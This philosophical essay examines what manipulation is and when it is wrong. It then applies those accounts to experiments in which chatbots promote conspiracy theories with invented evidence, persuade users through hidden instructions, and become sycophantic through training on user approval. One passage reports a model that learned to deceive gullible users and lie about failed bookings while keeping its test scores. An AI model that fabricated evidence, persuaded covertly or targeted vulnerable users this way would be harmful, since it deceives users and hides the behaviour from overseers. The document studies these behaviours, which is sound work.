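Cohen rejects even the presumption, writing in his 2025 book that manipulation is "not even typically bad". He thinks it seems bad because the most extreme examples are. He still accepts that manipulation is often morally bad, which is compatible with his first claim if harmless manipulation, like the host's, is much more common than the harmful kind.

Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation isn't pro tanto wrong, since no single wrong-making feature is present in every case. Some manipulation involves no deception, some involves no exploitation, and some shows no disrespect for autonomy. But every case could still be wrong in some respect, with deception making one wrong and exploitation another. To rule this out, Cohen needs at least one case of manipulation with no wrong-making feature at all.

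The host may provide it. She exploits nobody, and her guest would probably thank her if he knew. Her laughter is slightly insincere, though she could leave it out and just choose a subject that suits him. But the less she pretends, the less her behaviour looks like manipulation, and someone who doubts Cohen's conclusion can say that choosing a good topic is simply considerate.

Cohen also considers the weaker claim that manipulation is always bad in some way, even if it isn't wrong. He replies that it works as a "social lubricant", helping people cooperate, get past psychological barriers and understand each other when rational persuasion would fail or backfire. He finds it implausible that something so indispensable to a good human life is bad in itself. But something indispensable can still be bad in some way, as surgery is because it wounds the patient. Cohen's argument is stronger for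 tact than for Irving's guilt trip, because the guest loses nothing he would want back, whereas Tonya may regret deciding out of guilt that the facts didn't justify.

Noggle also started from how common manipulation is, but drew nearly the opposite lesson. He observed in 1996 that people who would never assault or rob anyone often manipulate their friends and families, and concluded that manipulation makes up a large share of the wrongs people do to each other.

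### Harm

When manipulation is wrong, the most obvious explanation is that it harms the target. Harm accounts for much of what is wrong with Iago's behaviour, but the patient, Tonya and the guest all seem to benefit. If only harm to the target could make manipulation wrong, Irving's guilt trip would not be wrong in any respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few if any philosophers defend this view, and that showing that paternalistic nudges help people does not by itself settle the dispute about them.

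A defender of the harm account can reply that well-meant manipulation helps people less than it seems to. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* discusses the film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly arranges other people's happiness, for instance by convincing a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to reconcile before he died. The draft proposes a "veto power view", on which love, pleasure and other goods benefit people only if they are willing to have them. People can also be unwilling to get a good thing in a particular way. A woman who is looking for love may not want her friends to seat her next to a carefully chosen man at dinner. On this view, their scheme would then not benefit her even if it succeeded.

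The draft allows for surprise parties, because the planners can presume that the guest would welcome them. It also allows that manipulation may be a justifiable last resort for a depressed person whose interests have "shriveled to a nub". Both exceptions are plausible, but the view is harder to accept in Tonya's case. If she would have objected to the guilt trip, the view seems to imply that it did her no good, even though it kept her away from a man who beat her.

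In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) offers a simpler argument from welfare. Manipulation displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. If people usually know more about their own lives than those who try to steer them, manipulation will often do harm even when the manipulator means well. This supports a general presumption against manipulation, but it doesn't explain what is wrong in a case like Tonya's, where the friend clearly knows better.

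### Autonomy and Sarah Buss's objection

Sunstein also makes a Kantian argument that manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. Medical ethicists rely on a similar idea when they say that manipulation invalidates consent. But Irving is helping Tonya keep to a decision she made autonomously, and the doctor is helping his patient choose as she would when well. If manipulation is wrong only when it undermines autonomy, neither seems to do anything wrong.

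The autonomy theorist can accept this, but a more promising reply is that Irving undermines Tonya's autonomy for an evening and strengthens it over the following years. The short-term loss would explain why an honest method would have been better, and the long-term gain would explain why he was still right to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply will not satisfy people who think it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even to increase it later.

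In a 2005 article, Sarah Buss argues that the duty not to manipulate people has relatively little to do with autonomy. She says manipulators don't take away the target's ability to choose, and usually rely on it. The interrogator's lie works only because the bomber decides for herself that silence is useless. Buss also argues that an autonomous person would have no reason to reject all manipulation. She calls manipulation and deception "pervasive forms of human interaction which are often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is courtship, where people who are falling in love may hide their eagerness or keep each other guessing.

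The best answer to her first point is that autonomy can include more than the ability to choose. People who choose based on false information are less able to achieve the ends they have chosen, even though their values and reasoning are intact. The answer to her other point is that an autonomous person may welcome some manipulation in courtship, such as a man acting slightly mysterious on a first date, and reject other kinds, such as a man pretending to want children.

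These replies keep the link between manipulation and autonomy, but the link then explains less. If autonomy includes achieving one's ends, the interrogator reduces the bomber's autonomy by stopping her from killing people, but an officer who found the bomb by chance would do the same without manipulating her. If only unwelcome manipulation reduces autonomy, much of the explanation depends on what the target would agree to.

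### Using someone's own reasoning

Renzo accepts that manipulators rely on the target's power to choose, and thinks this is what is wrong with manipulation. In a 2025 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that the manipulator co-opts the target's practical agency, which is then "turned against itself". Kant held that nobody should treat another person's humanity merely as a means. He considered rational agency central to humanity, so a manipulator who achieves an end through the target's own deliberation breaks this rule especially directly. This explains why people may feel more violated when someone tricks them into opening a door than when someone breaks it down.

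The account seems to fit selfish manipulation best, since Irving is not using Tonya for any purpose of his own. Renzo replies that Irving has made her happiness his end but isn't treating her as someone free to decide whether and how to pursue it. He is still imposing an end on her, even though she shares it.

The reply is convincing if Tonya has never asked for Irving's help. But if she had told him, on the day she left, to say whatever it took to stop her from going back, he would be carrying out her instructions, and the charge that he is imposing his own end would be much weaker. The reply is also less convincing in the case of the depressed patient, who currently cannot use the freedom that the doctor supposedly fails to respect.

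### Mistakes

Noggle's explanation follows from his definition. If manipulation works by inducing mistakes, it is bad because mistakes are bad, even when the target benefits. Tonya feels guiltier than she should, and the bomber believes something false about her accomplice. The account also explains why showing Tonya her diary would be better, since that would influence her without inducing a mistake.

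Cohen questions whether mistakes have the right kind of badness to explain why manipulation is wrong. People often make mistakes without anyone wronging them. A customer who miscounts her own change loses a few coins, but if the cashier miscounts it on purpose, the cashier also wrongs her, even though the size of the mistake may be the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about whether the badness of a mistake can explain why people often experience manipulation as a violation.

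Noggle could answer that it matters who causes a mistake. A broken leg is bad however it happens, which is why breaking someone else's leg is wrong. Similarly, the badness of mistakes would explain why people have a duty not to cause them in others. This is a good reply, but it needs a further principle about what people owe each other, and Kantians would say that this principle is the real explanation.

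### Gibert's appeal to other rights

Gibert thinks all these accounts misidentify what makes manipulation wrong. In her abstract, reprinted in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), she rejects the standard view that manipulation is wrong because it impairs, bypasses or non-rationally influences the target's practical reasoning. On her "Reductive View", manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference.

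She supports this with cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse without seeming to wrong him. In one, which Parmer describes, a saleswoman shows a customer the expensive suits first so that the prices of the sweaters and ties will seem low. In another, a basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, to get him to take bad risks. Parmer answers that people do criticise such tactics, and that even if they are permissible, the conventions of trade and sport may make them so.

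Gibert's view requires judging each tactic separately. If Irving lied to Tonya about her sister, he may have infringed her right not to be misled. If he only reminded her, truthfully and at length, how upset her sister would be, he may not have infringed any right. The doctor's case depends on whether patients have a right to hear both rates. The host infringes no right, and the bomber has probably lost any right that would protect her secret.

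The main difficulty is to identify a right that each wrongful case violates, without inventing rights to fit the cases. In Gibert's example, Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who is not tall. Molly truthfully tells Tom that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of such rights, and so hasn't explained why people should have a right not to be misled but no right not to be manipulated.

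In an abstract for the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Annual Conference 2026* (2026), Sean Aas agrees with Gibert that making someone's reasoning worse is not always wrong. But he thinks that some high-pressure sales tactics that overwhelm people's mental defences are wrong, even though they involve no deception, coercion or independent harm. He concludes that people have a distinct right to mental integrity, comparable to the right against bodily intrusion.

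Gibert could say that such salespeople infringe this right. A critic might object that it is just a right against manipulation under another name. The best reply is that a right to mental integrity would also protect people from interference that is not ordinary manipulation, such as someone secretly altering their brains, so there are reasons to believe in it that don't depend on the sales cases. Unlike a right against all manipulation, it would also permit manipulation that people can easily resist.

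### How the width of the definition affects the verdict

The evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues use "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for "influence". Manipulation in that sense isn't presumptively wrong, since it includes giving someone directions. Cohen's concept is narrower but still includes the host. On the Mistake Account, she manipulates her guest only if she induces a mistake, for example by making him think he is funnier than he is. If she only relieves an unfounded fear, she isn't manipulating him, because she is correcting a mistake.

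How often manipulation is wrong depends on which acts the definition includes. Suppose that in one week a woman influences people 100 times by something other than argument. In 90 cases she is tactful or charming, and does nothing wrong. In the other 10 she tricks or pressures someone, and 8 of these acts are wrong. If only trickery and pressure count as manipulation, 80 per cent of her manipulation is wrong, but if all 100 acts count, the figure is 8 per cent.

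However, a moral presumption against manipulation doesn't depend only on how often manipulation is wrong. Most cuts that surgeons make are justified, but each one still needs a justification. The presumption depends more on what manipulative acts have in common, and a wider definition leaves them with less. If they all induce mistakes, there is at least one objection to each of them, but there is no general objection if they share only the use of something besides argument, since nearly all conversation involves that.

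Noggle and Cohen therefore disagree less about the host than their general claims suggest. Both can say that she did nothing wrong, and they differ mainly over whether to call what she did manipulation. Their disagreement about Irving is more substantive. Both can say that what he did was manipulation and that he was right to do it, but only Noggle's theory implies that there was something bad about it.

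## The definitions applied to chatbots that argue about conspiracy theories and politics

Irving talks to Tonya only once, so nobody can find out what she would have done if he had been honest with her. Researchers can make that kind of comparison with a chatbot. They can have the same model argue for a claim with half the participants and against it with the rest, allow or forbid it to lie, and tell it to hide or disclose its purpose. Most of the experiments measure how much people change their minds, but the conditions also differ in features used to define manipulation.

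### Arguing for and against the same theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. To take part, people had to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a chatbot that the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Participants sent four or five messages on average, then rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true.

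The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first two, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. In the third, they required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
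|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed (1,092 people) | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard (814 people) | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, accurate arguments only (818 people) | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model could lie, it was about as good at spreading the theories as at refuting them. But very large changes were more common after refutation. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it.

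Participants did not think less of the chatbot for misleading them. In the first experiment, average trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 on a seven-point scale after the chatbot argued for a theory and by 0.37 after it argued against one. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger. The second experiment gave similar results, although the difference in trust was not quite statistically significant. According to one sentence in the paper, the refuting chatbot received higher ratings across all four experiments. This contradicts the abstract, so the finding about trust and ratings is less secure than the changes in belief.

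Everyone who had heard arguments for a theory then had a second conversation, in which another copy of GPT-4o corrected the false claims. This lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving it 5.8 and 3.2 points below its level before the first conversation. The corrections came immediately, so the results don't show how well a correction works on someone who has held the belief for months.

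### True claims and false conclusions

One participant in the second experiment was 49 per cent confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and made up evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99 per cent. After the correction, it fell to 10 per cent.

The trickery account clearly covers this case, because the participant acquired false beliefs about the evidence and the aircraft. Whether or not GPT-4o can intend anything, we can treat the researchers as the influencers, because they wrote its instructions knowing that it would mislead people. They warned participants beforehand that some information might be inaccurate, and corrected it afterwards. These steps help to justify what they did, but it can still be manipulation on a non-moralised definition.

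The chatbot that argued against the theories also made some false claims. Someone who gives up the chemtrails theory because of an invented study now falsely believes that the study is real. On the trickery account, inventing the study is manipulative even though it supports a true conclusion, much like the interrogator's lie to the bomber, which saves a city.

The third experiment shows the reverse, with mostly true claims supporting a false conclusion. The model still raised belief by 4.6 points, and Costello and colleagues think it did so by "paltering", or misleading people with true statements. The model could pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context, as Iago did with his remark about Desdemona's father. Lies were not essential in the earlier experiments either. In each of the first two, arguments for a theory raised belief by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations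 with the most accurate claims.

A definition that covered only false statements would therefore miss much of the deception. Defining deception as intentionally causing a false belief avoids this problem. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Paltering also complicates this distinction, because it deceives people with claims they can inspect.

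### Whether the chatbot got around people's judgement

The complete bypassing definition does not fit any of these conversations, since participants read and replied to arguments and changed their minds because of what seemed to be evidence. Even an invented study persuades only people who give weight to evidence. The pressure account also fits poorly, because participants could end the conversation after their second message and lost nothing by disagreeing.

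The fourth experiment's results also suggest that participants still used some of their own judgement. They wrote mock social media posts about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to post them. After arguments against a theory, the proportion of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After arguments for it, the proportion rose by at most 8.8 points, even with models that had greatly increased belief. Some participants may have been more willing to believe a claim than to repeat it in public.

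Defining manipulation as subverting reason is more promising. If participants wanted to know the truth, false evidence kept their reasoning from reaching it, though the reasoning itself may have been sound. That is enough for subversion on Gorin's narrow version. Accurate refutation, by contrast, helped them reach the truth.

People may also reason less critically with a chatbot than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued against participants' opinions on matters such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person. In pilot studies, people said that an AI has no real opinions or that its position is fixed, so there seemed little point in trying to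 change its mind.

That is a sensible reason not to try to convince a chatbot, but it doesn't justify agreeing with one. People who stop looking for counterarguments may miss some that would have changed their minds. A company that knew this and relied on it would be exploiting a flaw in its users' reasoning. But the flaw would help an honest chatbot as much as a dishonest one, so it can't distinguish the two sides in the conspiracy experiments.

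### Arguing whichever side it is given

Reason-tracking accounts may count even accurate refutation as manipulation. The researchers assigned the sides at random, and the same model would have argued the other side just as confidently. The side it argued was therefore not evidence of anything, just like Hugo's recommendation of the same insurance policy to everyone.

Participants seem to have taken much of what the chatbot said on trust. This counts against a first reply, that they did not have to rely on the chatbot's choice of side because they could judge its arguments, as jurors judge a defence lawyer's. Jurors also hear a prosecutor, but the participants heard only one side. They also had little chance to check factual claims during a short conversation, and their views moved about as far when over a fifth of the claims were false as when fewer than one in twenty were.

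A better reply looks at the people who choose the side. Suppose that a health agency investigates rumours about vaccines and has a chatbot argue against those it finds to be false. The agency makes mistakes, so the chatbot argues against 90 per cent of false rumours and 10 per cent of true ones. A user who thinks that a rumour has a 50 per cent chance of being false then hears the chatbot argue against it:

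probability that the rumour is false = (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

The model would argue for any position, but the agency uses it only to argue for positions the evidence supports, so the influence as a whole tracks reasons. This reply doesn't apply to the experiments, which assigned sides at random, but it would apply to many real uses of the same technology.

The agency would also have to care about how the chatbot argues. If it let the chatbot invent studies in support of true conclusions, which Gorin calls paternalistic manipulation, the same method would work equally well for false ones. In the third experiment, an instruction to be accurate weakened the arguments for the theories much more than the arguments against them, which suggests that such an instruction can help. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't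 try to, and often it presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it had 64 per cent of the effect of the standard version.

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four models that were among the leading ones at the time. The instructions again permitted lying. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied. When they argued for a theory, they raised belief by 23.2, 16.1 and 20.9 points respectively, and between 41 and 89 per cent of their claims were false. When told to promote a theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused in another 15.6 per cent, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

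GPT-5.2 seems to follow reasons rather than its instructions when it influences people. But nearly all the theories in the experiment were false, so the results cannot show whether the model was responding to the evidence or opposing anything that sounded like a conspiracy theory. Researchers could find out by telling it to argue that the Watergate cover-up never happened. If it readily agreed, it would be a reliable guide only when the conspiracy theory happened to be false.

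### Persuasion that users are not meant to notice

The participants in these experiments knew that an AI was arguing with them, even if they did not know that it was allowed to lie. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tests the hidden influence account better, because it compares concealed persuasion with open persuasion.

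They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups for the next eight weeks. In one group, of 1,422 people, the chatbot had a confidential instruction about universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. Whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, the chatbot was to add one or two sentences against the user's position on the policy. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, the 632 people in one of these groups each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position.

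| | Hidden persuasion over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for or against a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in the impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Typical number of words in sentences naming the policy, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

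The hidden effect is tiny compared with how widely people's answers vary, which is what a standard deviation measures. The change of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. The main obstacle was that people seldom gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 per cent of the treated group's conversations, and four in ten people in that group never saw a mention, although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage one. Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations.

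On the hidden influence account, the first chatbot manipulated the people it influenced and the second did not, although the second changed attitudes about ten times as much. This result is coherent because the account defines manipulation by whether the influence is hidden, not by how large its effect is.

Users could read every word about basic income, but they could not see the chatbot's instruction, or that someone with the opposite opinion would have got the opposite argument. To discover this, a user would have had to compare her chatbot with other people's, which a user is unlikely to do. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could make the comparison by sending the same questions to many versions of the chatbot.

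Users whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it to a friend. They had also agreed to take part in a study that might expose them to persuasive information. Like Klenk's advertising expert Zaire, they knew that someone might be trying to influence them but did not know which remarks were part of the attempt.

Secrecy alone does not explain why the influence was so weak. In an earlier pilot, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to volunteer any harms. A comparison group got a balanced account, and the researchers paid people in both groups to discuss the subject. The one-sided instruction moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as the hidden remarks on basic income. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had almost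 disappeared by the end of the study. The comparison with basic income is rough because the topics differed, but it suggests that hidden persuasion can work when the subject comes up.

Reason-tracking accounts give a different result for the experiment on basic income. In both the hidden and open versions, the chatbot took whichever side the user rejected, so its choice of side did not depend on the merits of the policy. Gorin's definition therefore seems to imply that the open conversation was manipulation too. This is hard to accept if the user understands what the chatbot is doing. A friend who says "Let me argue the other side" does not manipulate his listener, because the listener does not take his choice of side as advice.

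It is less clear whether the participants understood the open chatbot in the same way. They could tell that it was trying to persuade them, but they may have thought it was defending the view best supported by the evidence. If so, they were relying on it to track reasons, which it did not do.

### Out-arguing debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows why persuasive strength is a poor test of manipulation, though people sometimes fear that a sufficiently persuasive AI would be manipulative simply because it is so hard to resist. Its four experiments, with 6,923 people, compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Most of the conversations concerned British policy issues, and participants rated their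 agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after.

The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In another test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Most of the effect on opinion had faded five to ten months later, though the AI's effect was still detectable at 1.9 points.

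The debaters were more persuasive than randomly chosen members of the public (8.3 points against 4.7). If persuasive power made influence manipulative, learning to argue well would make a person more manipulative, even if she argued honestly. The researchers also slowed the AI down until its messages were about as long as a debater's and took as long to arrive. It then did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Slowing it down reduced its effect by about four points, but nobody would think that a delay of a minute and a half turns manipulation into rational persuasion.

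How the AI persuades is more relevant. At full speed, it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up.

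Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims persuade better, but their data don't show which is correct. Each claim may add a little to the case, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two cases, people are responding to what they take to be reasons. In the third, someone could persuade them by adding worthless claims, which would exploit a mental shortcut much as Dr Rasmussin's statistic does. The same result could therefore come from rational persuasion or from subverting reason.

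The participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI, but concealing this may not have made the AI more persuasive. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as the work of an AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels. Tomaino's results suggest that, in a conversation, knowing about the AI can make people easier to persuade. As with Ms Jackson's statistic, whether the hidden influence account counts this influence as manipulation depends on what has to be hidden, because people can know the source of an influence without understanding its purpose.

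### What an experiment has to record

A change of opinion measures persuasion, but honest and dishonest methods can both produce it. Automated tests, which usually have one model try to persuade another, have the same problem. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models. In one test, a model defends a subjective claim, and in another, it tries to convince a second model of a factual error. Seven models came first on at least one test.

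Across the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with each other, but tests of manipulation did not agree with them or with each other. A refusal counts as a failure to persuade, so a low score may mean that a model is unwilling rather than unable. For example, GPT-5.2 would score badly as a promoter of conspiracy theories, although it was good at changing people's minds about them.

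To tell the definitions apart, researchers need to record different facts for each one.

| Definition | What to record |
|---|---|
| Trickery account | Whether the claims and the conclusion are true, and what faulty beliefs or emotions the chatbot's instructions aim at |
| Bypassing or subverting reason | Whether participants can tell good arguments from bad ones during the conversation, and whether they keep their new opinion once they have had time to check |
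| Hidden influence account | What participants know about the chatbot's purpose before anyone tells them, and how easily they could have found out |
| Pressure account | What it costs participants to disagree or leave |
| Reason-tracking account | What the chatbot argues when the facts are different, and how its operators chose the side |
| Indifference account | Why the designers chose this method over others |
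| Mistake Account | Whether participants form a faulty belief or emotion, or act against their own judgement |

An experiment could vary several of these factors at once. Researchers could collect health rumours, half of them true, and choose which side the chatbot argues either by examining the evidence or by tossing a coin. They could let it invent evidence or restrict it to true claims in their proper context, and either tell participants how they chose the side or say nothing, which makes eight versions in all. If they toss a coin but tell participants so and restrict the chatbot to true claims in context, only a reason-tracking account gives any ground for calling it manipulative. If they choose the side by examining the evidence but let the chatbot invent evidence, the trickery account applies even when the conclusion is true.

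Researchers could also ask participants whether they feel manipulated, but the answers may mix a description of what happened with disapproval of it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative dialogues with language models, treats identifying manipulation and morally evaluating it as separate tasks in its taxonomy. A questionnaire could do the same by asking first what the chatbot did and only later whether that was wrong.

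In some experiments, harm is part of what researchers look for. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 233 people on financial and emotional decisions. They describe the danger as AI systems exploiting biases and emotional vulnerabilities to steer people towards harmful outcomes. This focus is reasonable for safety research, but if harm were part of the definition, citing an invented study might count as manipulation when it spread a dangerous health rumour and not when it stopped one.

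## Manipulation without intention, tested on chatbots trained on users' approval

In the experiments on persuasion, someone told each chatbot what to argue. A chatbot can also learn to flatter, mislead or pressure people without being told to, because companies train chatbots partly on how users react to them. Most definitions of manipulation mention an intention, and in these cases it is hard to say whose it would be.

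### How approval selects for flattery

A chatbot trained on approval writes many replies, which vary partly by chance, and users give some of them a thumbs up and others a thumbs down. A training program then adjusts the model so that replies like the popular ones become more likely, without anyone having to ask why they were popular. The adjusted model goes back to talking to users, and the cycle repeats.

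Even a slight preference among users can have a large effect. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's replies are flattering and the rest are frank, and that users approve of 60 per cent of the flattering replies and 50 per cent of the frank ones. If each round of training makes the model reproduce the mix found among approved replies, then after one round:

share of flattering replies = (0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.118

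The ratio of flattering to frank replies grows by a fifth each round. After 12 rounds, about half the replies are flattering, and after 24 rounds about 90 per cent are.

In real training, developers often train a separate "reward model" to predict which replies people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sycophancy here means affirming a user's view even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. The paper proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among high-reward replies. The invented figures meet this condition, since flattery makes up 10 per cent of all replies but 11.8 per cent of the approved ones.

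Training on signals other than approval can favor other tactics. If a company trained a companion chatbot to prolong conversations, guilt-inducing replies to a goodbye would become more common as long as they kept users from leaving right away. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that a video platform trained on viewing time might steer people into long series, because viewers who have spent hours on a series are reluctant to give it up.

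### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions "in ways that were not intended". That Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

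OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings were therefore probably one cause among several.

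Users' approval favoured flattery in the decision to release the update, as well as in training. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company relied on the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

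OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". A disingenuous person pretends to hold an opinion they don't hold, but GPT-4o may have praised bad ideas only because similar praise had scored well, without having a different opinion to hide.

### What experiments on user feedback have found

Before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had reported more extreme behaviour in a laboratory. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well almost all the time, but within a few rounds it began to learn harmful behaviour.

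| Conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Support for the desire | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To say the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the dangers |
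| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In another version of the conversations about harmful desires, only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions made them sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users and give everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

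Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. These experiments show that training on ratings can produce such behaviour, but not how often real people would reward it.

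Later research suggests that real people's preference for agreement is fairly weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right.

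Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that well-meant instructions can increase sycophancy. Developers sometimes have a language model score replies in place of people. The researchers picked values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make such a model give agreement higher scores. They then trained a small model with scoring rules that either emphasised or suppressed these values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised it by 7 points across 14 models, without any further training.

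Language models show some deference even before anyone trains them on approval. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from those that had only learned to predict text to finished assistants. Even the text predictors shifted towards a wrong answer when the question included someone's claim that it was right, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. But they mostly kept their answer when a user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every finished assistant changed its answer after this objection more often than the text predictor it was built from. A sycophantic reply may therefore come from imitating human writing, from later training or from both.

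### What has to be intended

Under several definitions, the GPT-4o update was not manipulation if we treat OpenAI as the influencer. On Noggle's 1996 account, a manipulator tries to lead someone astray, and on Renzo's, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's response to reasons. OpenAI wanted people to like the update, but there is no sign that it wanted them to overrate their own ideas, and its published rules for its models discourage sycophancy. Noggle's later Mistake Account seems to leave more room for unintended manipulation because it defines manipulation by how the influence works.

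Marcia Baron requires less, holding that someone can manipulate another person if he aims to get them to do what he wants and shows "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she adds that he need not be aware of this aim. A salesman who will say anything to close a sale can therefore be a manipulator even if he never sets out to mislead anyone.

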